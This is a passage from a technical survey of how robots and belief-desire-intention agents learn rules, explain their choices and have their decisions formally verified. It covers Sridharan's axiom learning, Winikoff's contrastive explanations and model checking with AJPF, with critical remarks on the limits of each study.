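These thresholds favour strict rules. Much lower thresholds would also let through defaults, which are rules with exceptions, such as "large objects on small ones are usually unstable".

A learned precondition can also concern the robot's own body. In an example from Sridharan, a robot fails to lift a cup, observes that the cup is heavy and its own arm is light, and learns that a light arm cannot pick up a heavy cup. It can learn this only because its vocabulary already includes "heavy" and "light". If the cup had slipped because it was greasy, and the robot had no word for greasy, the tree could not have produced the right rule.

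### Merging and forgetting

Decision trees often produce several versions of one rule. The robot might learn that an object is unstable on anything irregular, and also that it is unstable on anything irregular and large. The second version is over-specified, since size makes no difference once the surface is irregular. It would do little harm in planning, but it could make an explanation misleading. A person who hears "because the ball is irregular and large" may conclude that a small irregular object would have been a stable support.

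To remove such duplicates, the robot groups axioms that have the same head and overlapping bodies. It builds a program from each possible combination of one axiom per group, uses each program to classify ten labelled scenes, and keeps the axioms in the most accurate program. Ten scenes is a small test, so two versions of a rule that differ only for unusual objects will often get the same score.

The robot also forgets axioms. Each axiom has a strength that decays exponentially unless the robot uses or relearns it, and the robot deletes axioms that become too weak. This removes rules that were accidents of the data or that no longer apply. But a rule about a rare danger may go unused for so long that the robot deletes it before needing it. Any proof that relied on the rule would then no longer apply to the robot.

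This learning depends on accurate observations, but the robot records anything above about 0.9 probability as fact, so small chances of error add up. If a scene description contained ten independent observations, each 90% likely to be right, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). One false observation can look like a failed prediction and start a search for a rule that does not exist. Repeated trials and the support thresholds offer some protection. This was needed in the tabletop experiments, where the robot's error rates for recognising spatial relations and for handling objects were each about 15%.

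### Twenty learning runs and 1,600 questions

To test the learning algorithm, the researchers removed five basic axioms about handling objects and ran the algorithm 20 times. Two were causal laws: picking something up puts it in the hand, and putting it down takes it out. The other three ruled out picking up an object that is below another, picking up anything with a full hand, and putting down something the robot is not holding.

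Sridharan measured precision, the share of learned axioms that were correct, and recall, the share of missing axioms that the robot recovered. Under strict scoring, which counted any superfluous condition as an error, precision was 69% and recall 78%. Under relaxed scoring, which ignored superfluous conditions, they were 96% and 95%. So the robot nearly always learned the right axiom but often added an irrelevant condition. For example, it learned that putting an object down takes it out of the robot's hand, provided that the robot is not holding some other object. The relaxed scores are the fairer guide to planning, but the strict ones matter more for explanations, because a superfluous condition can end up in the answer.

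The next experiment tested whether the learned axioms improved plans. It used 40 real scenes, in which a two-armed Baxter robot rearranged five to seven objects on a table, and 40 simulated scenes with seven to nine objects. Each scene had five goals, giving 200 real and 200 simulated planning problems. The robot solved each problem with and without the learned axioms.

| Share of plans | Real scenes, without | Real scenes, with | Simulated scenes, without | Simulated scenes, with |
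|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 40% | 90% | 14% | 30% |
| Sub-optimal | 11% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| Incorrect | 49% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The learned axioms eliminated incorrect plans. In Sridharan's figures for the simulated scenes, sub-optimal plans rose from 46% to 70%, although he writes that the axioms reduced their number. He explains that almost every sub-optimal plan was for a goal the robot could reach only by making an exception to a default. Plans also became 15% longer in real scenes and 23% longer in simulated ones, probably because a robot without the axioms takes physically impossible shortcuts, such as holding two blocks at once.

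In the explanation test, the robot answered four questions about each plan, 800 in total for each kind of scene. It had to describe the plan, justify one action chosen at random, say why it could not have done a slightly altered version of that action, and justify a related belief. Precision is the share of facts in the robot's answer that also appear in a reference answer, and recall is the share of reference facts that the robot gave. Each cell shows the score without the learned axioms, then with them.

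| Question | Real: precision | Real: recall | Simulated: precision | Simulated: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plan | 78.5% → 100% | 67.5% → 100% | 70.8% → 100% | 58% → 100% |
| Why action X? | 76.3% → 95.3% | 66.8% → 95.3% | 65.6% → 93% | 57% → 93% |
| Why not action X? | 96.6% → 96.6% | 64% → 100% | 90.5% → 96.4% | 65.2% → 100% |
| Why belief Y? | 96.7% → 99% | 95.6% → 100% | 92.7% → 98.4% | 90.3% → 99.2% |

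Describing a plan only requires listing its actions, so the low scores in the first row probably reflect bad plans more than bad descriptions. Answers to questions about beliefs improved least because many of those questions did not depend on the missing axioms. The few errors remaining with the learned axioms were mostly unnecessary facts in the answers.

These scores are good, but they measure only how well the robot's answers matched the reference answers its designers supplied. Nobody outside the project judged whether the answers were clear or useful, and Sridharan leaves studies with people to future work. The baseline is also weak. It lacked the five axioms and could not learn them, and a robot that does not know it needs a free hand is almost bound to plan badly. The comparison shows that learning can restore the knowledge the researchers removed, but not that decision trees do this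 better than another learning method would.

The questions were also fairly easy. Every "Why not X?" question was about an action the robot could not have taken. The tests left out the harder case of an action that was possible but not chosen, as well as "what would happen if?" questions. Scenes had at most nine objects, so the results are weak evidence of performance in a cluttered kitchen.

### Working with unfamiliar teammates

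More recent work by Sridharan's group looks at larger settings, often with other agents. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with people or machines without prior coordination, as a robot might when it joins a rescue team. The agent then has to predict what its teammates will do, as well as know the rules of the world.

*Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2023) combines logical planning with small "fast and frugal" trees that make these predictions. Each tree answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether a teammate will now pick up the book, and can give an answer at every level, so the agent often needs to check only one or two facts. In two simulated games, one about defending a fort and one based on football, the agent did as well as or better than methods that rely on large amounts of data. The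 axioms stayed fixed in that work, but the same researchers' later paper, *Explanation and Knowledge Acquisition in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, added the ability to learn axioms and answer questions.

The architecture first used language models to guess upcoming tasks. In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2025), an agent helps with chores in VirtualHome, a simulated household. With one agent and one human, the household has about 10²⁵ possible states, compared with fourteen in the block scene. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, proposes upcoming tasks, a simple checker removes or reorders those that don't fit the household, and the logical planner plans the current task and the next one together. If the agent is fetching eggs for breakfast, it can take out the ingredients for lunch on the same trip.

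Over 100 daily routines, the full system needed 26.8 steps on average. Without predictions of the human's actions it needed 1.1 times as many, without task anticipation 1.3 times, and without either 1.4 times. When the language model chose every action, the routines took 1.5 times as many steps, even though the researchers corrected its errors up to three times per trial. That last result is weak evidence about today's much stronger models. The "human" was an answer set program, and the researchers measured only steps and time. They left explanations and revising axioms in this setting to future work.

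*Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026), which Sridharan co-wrote, also tested performance and not explanations. Its simulated robot predicts that a person with poor balance may drop a glass of water. The robot can carry the glass itself or have a mop ready, and a probabilistic planner weighs the effort of each precaution against the chance of an accident. The method for the block-stacking robot would not easily answer the obvious question, "why did you fetch the mop?" It looks for an obstacle that the action removed for a later action, but a mop fetched as a precaution may never be needed. A good answer would have to mention the chance of a spill.

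The group's newest full account, *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026), brings learning and explanation together in VirtualHome. The agent can now learn from remarks, for instance that an agent can't put the cake in the microwave because the door is shut. It does so in five steps:

1. GPT-4o mini turns the remark into one or more candidate axioms, and the agent discards any that do not have the right form.
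2. If the remark mentions an unknown object, the language model assigns it to a known category, and the agent uses the most specific one that fits.
3. The agent looks up synonyms of the verb, so that it does not store "pick" and "grab" as two different actions.
4. It replaces names with variables, so that the rule covers more than this cake and this microwave.
5. It adds the axiom if its program does not already contain it.

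The agent then tries newly learned actions in different simulated states and uses decision trees to find what the remark left out. The thresholds are looser than for the blocks. A branch needs 90% agreement and only 2% of the data, though a candidate axiom must also pass a 90% support test. One rule learned this way says that an agent cannot switch on an appliance while its door is open:

¬occurs(switch_on(R, E), I) ← holds(opened(E), I)

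A false remark could be hard to undo. The first step checks an axiom's form, not its truth, and the later search looks for missing conditions and missing effects. Neither directly identifies a false prohibition. An agent that wrongly believes it cannot open the fridge will not plan to open it, so it has no chance to discover the mistake during its ordinary work.

The 2026 version also answers more questions. Asked about the last action of a plan, the agent now cites the goal, whereas the older procedure gave no explanation. For "what would happen if?" questions, it simulates the coming steps, using its trees to predict what each teammate will do, and it can report which branches led to a prediction. Dodampegama and Sridharan, in *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, describe this as explaining the decisions of other agents. That description claims too much when the teammate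 is a person, because the branches explain why the agent expected the person to pick up the book, and the person may have had different reasons.

Unlike the 2025 study, *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* sets out to test explanations. Of its seven hypotheses, four are about task performance and anticipation, two are about learned knowledge, and the last is that the agent can generate relational descriptions as explanations of its own and others' decisions and beliefs. Researchers can confirm it entirely in simulation, without finding out whether the answers helped anyone who asked a question.

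## How does an agent with beliefs, goals and plans explain a choice?

Sridharan's procedures have trouble with actions that were possible but not chosen. These are easier to handle in a BDI agent, because its library usually contains several plans for the same goal. A program can look up the plans the agent didn't choose and find out what ruled them out or why the agent ranked them lower.

### A tree of options

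The standard example comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?* Jo, an academic visiting another university, needs coffee and has three ways to get it. If Jo were a BDI agent, the program would amount to a goal-plan tree, with the main goal at the top and actions at the bottom:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
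      - Get own card, if Jo has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee there
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to Ann's office, get a coffee pod, get coffee there
  - Shop coffee, if Jo has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop, pay, get coffee there

Each action also has preconditions and effects. Getting coffee in the kitchen, for instance, requires Jo to be there with a card.

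*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of choice. In a free choice, the agent may take any option whose condition holds. In an ordered choice, it takes the first such option on a list. In an exclusive choice, no two conditions can hold at once. Both choices in the coffee tree are free, so the agent may have to weigh one available option against another.

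### Desires, beliefs and valuings

In this approach, an explanation is a set of explanatory factors of three types. The types come from Bertram Malle's research on the reasons people give for their own behaviour.

- A **desire** is a goal that the action served. The program finds it by looking upwards from the action in the tree. It skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
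- A **belief** is a condition that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. The program leaves out preconditions that an earlier step in the plan was bound to achieve. To explain getting coffee at the shop, it does not mention being at the shop, since going there was part of the plan.
- A **valuing** is a preference for the chosen option over another that was also available.

Suppose Ann is out, Jo has money, and both Jo's own card and a colleague's are available. Jo gets the card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?" This table lists the six factors in the full answer. The last column shows which of them remain if the person adds "instead of a colleague's?"

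| Factor | Type | Kept with the foil? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |
| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |

Saying that Jo preferred the kitchen to the shop doesn't explain why Jo preferred it. To explain such preferences, *Why Bad Coffee?* labels each option with its quality, cost and distance, and ranks these attributes. If Jo ranks quality first but still goes to the kitchen, the program can explain that the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

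The same work adds two factors. A preparatory factor has the form "I did this in order to be able to do that later", as do Sridharan's answers to "why action X?" A failure factor is an option that the agent tried without success. If Jo fails to get office coffee because Ann left for a meeting just before Jo arrived, Jo can give that failure as part of the explanation for then going to the shop.

When Winikoff and colleagues asked people to rank explanations, valuings were the part most strongly associated with a high rank, and people did not favour explanations with preparatory factors. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko also found evidence that explanations with only one factor are too short.

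### What the foil removes

Winikoff treats the foil as a filter on the full explanation. Let A(X) be the set of goals above the action X in the tree, and A(F) the set above the foil F. The filter works as follows:

1. Keep a desire, or the condition of a chosen option, only if it belongs to X itself or to a goal in A(X) but not in A(F).
2. Keep a rejected alternative only if the agent rejected it at a goal in A(X) but not in A(F), or at the lowest goal that X and F share.
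3. Keep the preconditions of X, but drop those of earlier actions.

The third rule is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Someone who asks about one action presumably found the earlier ones unsurprising, so doesn't need to hear about them.

In the example, both cards have the same goals above them: get coffee, kitchen coffee and get a staff card. The first rule therefore removes the desire for kitchen coffee and the belief that a staff card was available, which would have been equally good reasons for borrowing a card. The lowest shared goal is to get a staff card, so the second rule keeps the preference between cards. It removes the factors about Ann and the shop, because Jo settled those matters higher up the tree.

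The filter removes fewer factors when the foil is further away. Suppose the question is "why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" The lowest shared goal is now the top one, and the rules keep all six factors. A stricter filter would remove two of them, Ann's absence and the preference for Jo's own card, because they are irrelevant to the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

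To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations usually are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees modelled on an existing 22-node tree for a pancake-making agent. Each had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and between two and five children for each goal. For every action and every valid foil, a program counted the factors in both explanations. The median number of factors in the contrastive explanation stayed roughly level once the full explanation exceeded about ten. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for logistics.

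A filter can only shorten an explanation, so the useful result is how much it shortens long ones. The test counted factors but did not assess whether those left after filtering answered the question. It covered only questions with a stated foil, meaning the alternative that the choice is compared with.

### When the person leaves out the foil

When the foil is only implied, Winikoff's method considers every valid foil and keeps a factor if it belongs in the answer for at least one of them. A foil is valid if the agent did not do it and if the foil and the actual action could have been the first steps of different options for the same goal.

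The valid foils for getting Jo's own card are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The shop foil alone keeps all six factors, so the method does not shorten the explanation. Jo must get a card before going to the kitchen, so going to the kitchen can never be the first step of an option and has no valid foils. Taken literally, the definition then produces an empty explanation, though an agent could give the full one instead.

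An agent could give shorter answers by guessing which alternative, or foil, the questioner has in mind, but the guess may be wrong. In one of Winikoff's examples, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. Its full explanation is that the first side is ready, that it wants to cook and make pancakes, and that it has a spatula. If it assumes the foil is tossing the pancake in the air, it says only "I have a spatula", which doesn't explain why it flipped the pancake at that moment. Participants in Winikoff's study preferred the full explanation.

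### Explaining from a record of the run

A tree shows what an agent can do, but an explanation has to fit what the agent did on a particular occasion. The two can differ when an action is repeated.

Suppose Jo goes to the shop for coffee twice in one day. In the morning Ann is out, and Jo prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee. In the afternoon Ann is in, but Jo prefers shop coffee to both kitchen coffee and the coffee in Ann's office. The tree has one node for going to the shop and one condition for whether Ann is in. If a program has stored only the morning's value for that condition, it will wrongly explain the afternoon trip partly by Ann's absence and omit a real reason, that Jo preferred shop coffee to Ann's.

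Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, avoid this error by deriving the factors from a time-stamped record of the run. Their framework is for agents written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language, and in particular for Jason, a platform that runs such agents. A question specifies an action, a time and, optionally, a foil. If the agent did not perform the action at that time, there is nothing to explain. Otherwise the program finds the plan that contained the action and the time at which the agent adopted it. It then collects these factors:

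- the goal of the plan, as a desire;
- the condition that made the plan applicable, as a belief;
- any precondition of the action that earlier steps had not already ensured, as a belief;
- the failed condition of each other plan for the same goal, as a belief;
- the preference that decided the matter if another plan was also applicable, as a valuing.

If the plan was part of a larger plan, the program does the same for the larger plan. Each factor is labelled with the time at which it affected the choice.

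The test case is a cleaning robot that moves from one location to the next until it finds garbage. It finds none at time 1 and moves on, then finds some at time 2 and picks it up. When asked about the pick-up, the program lists the beliefs that there was no garbage at time 1 and that there was garbage at time 2. Without the times, these beliefs would contradict each other. The program also lists the goals involved, such as taking the garbage away, and reports that the garbage at time 2 ruled out the plan of moving on.

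The explanations depend on several assumptions about the recorded data:

1. The record contains the agent's beliefs, the steps it carried out, and the plans it adopted, with actual objects in place of variables.
2. Each step belongs to only one adopted plan. If two plans share a step, the programmer has to give the copies different names.
3. The program uses preconditions and effects only where they are explicitly available. Where they are missing, it leaves out the corresponding factors.
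4. It traces only simple inferences between beliefs, such as from visible debris to a dirty room. It does not follow recursive rules or rules that involve "not".
5. To report a valuing, it needs to know which plans were applicable and what preference decided between them.

The fifth assumption often fails in Jason, which by default takes the first applicable plan in the programmer's list. The program then reports why earlier plans in the list did not apply, and adds a valuing only if it has separate information about preferences. This keeps the explanation faithful, because a preference the agent never consulted was not a reason for its choice.

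Winikoff and colleagues argue that gaps in the data can make an explanation less specific but not incorrect. This holds only if the record is accurate. They translated the cleaning robot's run by hand, so they have not yet shown with their prototype that a Jason agent can automatically supply a record in the required form. The framework does not yet fully cover plans triggered by a change in belief or actions with uncertain outcomes.

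A record can also be used to find the event that ruled out the alternative. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* describes a household robot that orders beer online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. Their method finds the plan behind the order and the most similar plan that would have fetched a beer. It then lists the conditions that only the second plan required and searches the record for the last event that made each one false. Here, the robot had looked in the fridge and stopped believing there was beer inside. The owner learns both when and why fetching a beer became impossible.

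However, *Ex-Plan* assumes that something blocked the alternative. If both plans were applicable and the agent took the one listed first, no event blocked the other. The agent then has to explain its choice by a preference, if it had one, or by the order of its plans.

### Finding where two accounts diverge

A robot's choice may surprise someone because they are mistaken about its situation or its program. Listing the robot's reasons can help, but the person still has to compare them with their assumptions. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) turn that comparison into a conversation. The human and the agent each have their own version of the run, and they reveal parts of these until they find a difference.

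The example program controls a rover that has to collect a sample. The rover moves to a waypoint, then to the sampling location, where it drills. The plan for each move requires the rover to believe that the terrain is safe.

Suppose the rover stops at the waypoint and its operator asks why it did not make the second move. The rover can reply by asking why she expected the move. She names the plan she had in mind, and the rover asks why that plan should have applied. She answers that the rover was at the waypoint, had the goal of reaching the sampling location and was on safe terrain. The rover accepts the first two points but disputes that the terrain was safe. When she asks why it believed the terrain was unsafe, it cites a sensor reading, so the conversation ends at an observation, as belief tracing does.

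A conversation can also end when it reveals a difference between the rover's program and the one the operator assumed. She may have assumed a plan that the rover doesn't have, or the wrong order of priority between two plans. For example, she might think that a robot at a waste store always inspects the walls before the barrels, when its program gives the two tasks equal priority.

The agent explains an action by a plan it chose earlier, the plan by its beliefs, and each belief by a sensor reading or a still earlier plan. The run has a first step, so every such conversation eventually ends. It can still be long, and Davies and Esfandiari object that a person may have to ask many follow-up questions before reaching the decisive fact.

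The method finds a disagreement without deciding who is right. If the rover's sensor was faulty, the operator may have been right about the terrain, and she learns something about the sensor. The method also assumes that both sides apply the program's rules correctly, which is demanding for a human. In the published demonstrations, both participants are software agents, with one playing the human.

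### The "why" button

Several researchers and organisations have proposed that robots have a button for asking "why did you do that?" In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues built a software prototype for agents written in Gwendolen, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) language. Engineers can also model-check Gwendolen programs. A user can ask why the agent performed an action, held a belief or had a goal.

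The prototype records key events as the agent runs, such as adopting a goal or selecting a plan. To answer a question, it follows the relevant events backwards. For example, the agent performed an action because it had selected a plan that included that action. It selected the plan because its beliefs met the plan's condition and an event, such as a new goal, required a plan.

An agent can switch between several intentions, so the event recorded just before an action may be unrelated to it. The prototype therefore numbers each intention and explains an action using only events that have the same number as the action's intention. For instance, if a robot checks its battery between choosing to clear some rubble and lifting it, the battery check will not appear as a reason for the lift.

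Such a chain would lead back to the start of the program if followed to its end. Koeman and colleagues therefore stop the explanation at the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention, and the user can click on parts of the answer to continue. For example, when a robot explains why it lifted some rubble, the user can click to ask why it believed it was at position (5, 5). The prototype also leaves out that earlier steps of a plan succeeded, because the researchers doubt that users would consider this part of an explanation.

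Programmers write an agent's beliefs and actions in code that most users can't read. A dictionary for each application translates them, so that `enactRoute(route2, t2)` becomes "enact route2 with target t2". The translation is easier to read but still means little to someone who doesn't know what route2 is. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to generate explanations at several levels of abstraction, since developers, designers and users have different needs.

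Koeman and colleagues also produced explanations for a drone that inspects oil rigs and chooses its path between the rigs' legs according to the wind and the acceptable risk. The drone's developers thought the explanations would be useful to the experts who would operate it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the operators did not take part and the researchers had not yet run a formal evaluation. The prototype also cannot answer "why not?" questions, so an operator who expected a different path has to work out why the drone didn't take it from the reasons for the path it took.

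### Explaining before anyone asks

A button helps only if the person presses it, and by then they may already be confused. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) want a robot to recognise when its next action will surprise someone and explain it in advance.

In one example, a user asks a robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door while holding cups.

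To detect a surprise, the robot stores a set N(a) of the actions that the user expects to follow each action a. If the robot is about to do b after a, and b is not in N(a), it explains b and adds b to N(a). The designer can start with likely pairs, such as opening a door and then going through it, and keep separate sets for different users. If the sets started empty, the robot would explain every pair of actions the first time it occurred.

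To explain a choice, the robot collects the conditions behind its current intention and behind the larger intentions which that intention serves. It then looks ahead in the plan for the first action that changes one of these conditions. In the dishwasher example, the condition is that the door is closed and the action is opening it, so the robot can explain that it is going to the dishwasher to open the closed door.

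The published algorithm for detecting surprises compares only consecutive actions within the same plan, so it never checks a plan's first action. If going to the dishwasher is the first step of the robot's plan, the algorithm will miss the surprise that motivates the method. Comparing that step with the last action of the previous plan would fix this.

The sets also don't record the reasons for an action. Once the robot has explained going from the table to the dishwasher, it will treat that sequence as expected, even if it makes the next trip because the dishwasher is leaking. The second trip could easily puzzle a user who understood the first.

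Wang and colleagues based their design on a survey of 33 people at academic institutions, who read descriptions of a robot's unexpected actions in a kitchen. The odds that a participant wanted an explanation were 3.3 times as high for each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale. Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness.

| What the explanation contained | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
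|---|---|
| The key conditions behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only a specific action | 1.53 |

The low rating for goals is understandable, since the user gave the robot its goal. Winikoff's filter would remove the goal for much the same reason, because the robot would have had it whichever way it went first.

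The survey supports explaining surprising actions and keeping the explanations short, but it did not test the algorithms. Participants read about actions the researchers had chosen as likely to be unexpected, so the results cannot show whether the stored sets would identify the same actions in a real kitchen. Wang and colleagues implemented the algorithms in a simulated household and left trials with physical robots to future work.

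## How can an agent's decisions be proved to meet a property?

A BDI agent can explain the choices it has already made. Someone who has to approve the agent for use also needs to know what it might choose in situations nobody has tried. Model checking addresses this by searching every run the agent's program allows. But a robot's runs also depend on the world, and nobody can write down everything the world might do. Dennis and colleagues therefore prove properties of a BDI agent's beliefs and decisions, and state separately what has to be true of the world.

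### Searching for a run that breaks the property

A model checker negates the property and turns the negation into an automaton, a machine that reads a run of the program state by state and accepts exactly those runs that break the property. The checker then combines the automaton with the program so that the two advance together, and looks for a run that the program allows and the automaton accepts. If a complete search finds none, every run of the program meets the property.

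The block-stacking arm's liveness property, ◇on(ball, orange), has the negation □¬on(ball, orange), which means the ball is never on the orange block. The automaton for this negation needs only one state. It stays in that state while the ball is elsewhere and has no transition for when the ball is on the orange block, so it rejects any run in which that happens.

Runs can go on forever, so the checker cannot read one to the end. Instead, it uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run visits at least one accepting state infinitely often. In a finite system, this requires a loop that contains an accepting state, so the checker searches for a reachable loop of this kind. In the block scene, it finds the endless shuffling of the blue block. That loop disappears once the model includes the arm's four-step plan and reliable grasps.

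Safety properties are simpler. The negation of "the gripper never holds an object with another on top" is that the gripper holds such an object at some point. The automaton stays in one state until this happens, then moves permanently to an accepting state. The checker therefore only has to determine whether the arm can reach a state that violates the property. With fourteen arrangements of the scene and two automaton states, it has at most 28 combinations to visit.

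### Checking the agent's own code

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a model checker for BDI programs, including those written in Gwendolen. Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, and AJPF runs it on a special version of the Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. Whenever the program could continue in several ways, this virtual machine saves the program's state, follows one option, and later returns to try the others. AJPF therefore explores the code that the robot will use. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that this happens before the robot starts work, so it does not slow the robot down.

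Dennis and colleagues add five operators to temporal logic so that properties can refer to the agent's reasoning.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B f (belief) | f follows from the agent's current beliefs |
| G f (goal) | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f (intention) | f is a goal, and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| A f (action) | The last action to change the environment was f, and this agent performed it |
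| P f (percept) | f is true in the environment in which the program runs, such as a simulation |

All five describe data in a running program, so AJPF can look up their values in each state.

Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, used the operators to check a simulated taxi that sometimes cannot avoid a crash. If the taxi believes that a collision is unavoidable and that hitting one of the obstacles would cause little damage, it must adopt the goal of hitting that one. If every obstacle would cause more damage than that, it must prefer moderate damage to high. AJPF verified this for a scenario with one ride and three obstacles, which produced 25,465 states. The result concerns the taxi's decision, which depends on the accuracy of its damage estimates.

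### From what happens to what the agent believes

Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can fully verify a robot together with its surroundings, because any model of the real world rests on assumptions, which tend to be hidden from users deep in the model's code. They therefore prove □B¬bad, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", instead of □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. Likewise, they replace ◇good with ◇B good.

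The formula is stricter than their reading of it. A robot arm that doesn't know whether a person's hand is under the gripper does not believe that something bad is happening, but it does not believe that all is well either. The difference matters in practice because AJPF's belief operator applies only to simple positive statements. An engineer can either require ¬B bad, which an ignorant agent satisfies, or introduce a belief such as "safe" and require the agent to hold it.

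Their cruise control example takes the second course:

□(A accelerate → B safe)

The car may accelerate only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. If it has received no information about the distance, it must not accelerate.

The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require a model of the road. AJPF gives the agent every combination of incoming information, whether or not it makes sense. In the cruise control check, this included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time, which a faulty sensor could produce. The approach is also suited to checking whether an agent would make the same decision as a human operator given the same information.

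The result can be combined with other proofs. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars never collide if they follow certain rules about distance and acceleration. Dennis and colleagues gave their agent further goals, such as driving at the speed limit and keeping to the left-hand lane, and showed that it still obeyed the safety rules.

The approach provides no guarantee about the world itself. Suppose the software that calculates the safe distance leaves out how far the car travels before it reacts. At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, the gap would be at least 30 metres too short. AJPF would still verify the property, because the car accelerates only when it believes that it is safe.

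### A search robot on nine squares

To draw conclusions about facts from an agent's beliefs, an engineer has to add assumptions about the world. Dennis and colleagues show how to do this with the example of a robot that searches a collapsed building, which they represent as a 3 × 3 grid. The robot picks a square it has not checked, moves there, and repeats this until its sensors report a human or it believes the whole area is empty.

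They first checked that the robot never leaves too early:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Each time the robot consults its sensors, AJPF tries both possibilities, that the robot sees a human and that it does not. The property therefore holds for any sequence of sensor reports, including false ones. They checked a second property in the same way:

□¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

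If the robot never believes that it sees a human, then for each of the nine squares, it will at some point believe that it is in that square.

Neither property shows that the robot will find anyone. For that, the researchers add three assumptions:

- **Correct sensors:** the robot believes that it sees the human exactly when the two are in the same square.
- **Correct movement:** the robot believes that it is in a square exactly when it is there.
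- **Stationary human:** the human stays in one square throughout.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the robot never believes that it sees the human.
2. By the second property, it will at some point believe that it is in the human's square.
3. By correct movement, it really is in that square at that moment.
4. The human has not moved, so the human is there too.
5. By correct sensors, the robot believes that it sees the human, which contradicts step 1.

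So the robot must at some point believe that it sees the human and, assuming its sensors are correct, the two are then in the same square. AJPF proved the property used in step 2, and a separate theorem prover confirmed that the conclusion follows.

If the human can move, step 4 fails. Suppose the robot searches row by row and has just started on the second row. The human steps from an unchecked square in that row into the first row, which the robot has already marked as empty. The robot then visits all the remaining squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Its sensors and motors have worked perfectly, and the run satisfies both properties that AJPF checked. The assumption is reasonable for somebody trapped under rubble but not for somebody wandering in shock.

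### How the search grows

The search robot was written as a demonstration. Dennis and colleagues also checked an existing program for satellites that fly in formation. Its developers had already tested it in simulation and on physical equipment, but the check exposed cases the tests had missed. For example, the program had no plan for a thruster that broke again after a successful repair, so the researchers added one.

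The size of the search depended heavily on what could go wrong.

| Check | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Leader of four satellites, changing formation | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The rows are not directly comparable because they concern different properties. When one thruster could fail, the researchers proved that the satellite would reach its position, assuming that repairs work. When three could fail, they proved only that the satellite would either reach its position or believe that a thruster was broken, because the automaton for the stronger property had become too large to build in a reasonable time.

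Part of the problem is the number of cases to check. An agent with ten yes-or-no inputs can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different combinations each time it reads them, and over a million different sequences in two readings. Many of these sequences lead to the same state, which saves some work, but each added input can still double the number of cases.

Extra goals have a similar effect. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, studied three warehouse robots that compete for space as they carry workpieces to a drop-off point. With one delivery per robot, the system had 1,799 states and the check took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries each, it had 45,743 states, about 25 times as many, and the check took more than seven hours, almost 290 times as long.

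They also describe a shortcut that checks each robot on its own and then all three together with one delivery each, for every combination of deliveries. This took 25 minutes instead of seven hours. Any error it finds is real, but finding none doesn't prove that the full system is safe, since a fault might appear only when two robots are both on their second delivery.

Running the real code also makes AJPF slow. Yang and Holvoet cite an earlier comparison in which AJPF took nine hours to verify a property that SPIN, a standard model checker, verified in 65 seconds. Their method translates the agent's program into a model that faster checkers can verify. This reintroduces the risk that the model and the program differ, so they prove that the translation preserves the program's behaviour.

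Another option is to check a smaller agent. *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies AJPF to a BDI agent that acts as a robot's safety function. Such an agent can have far fewer goals and plans than one that runs the whole task.

### Looking a limited number of steps ahead

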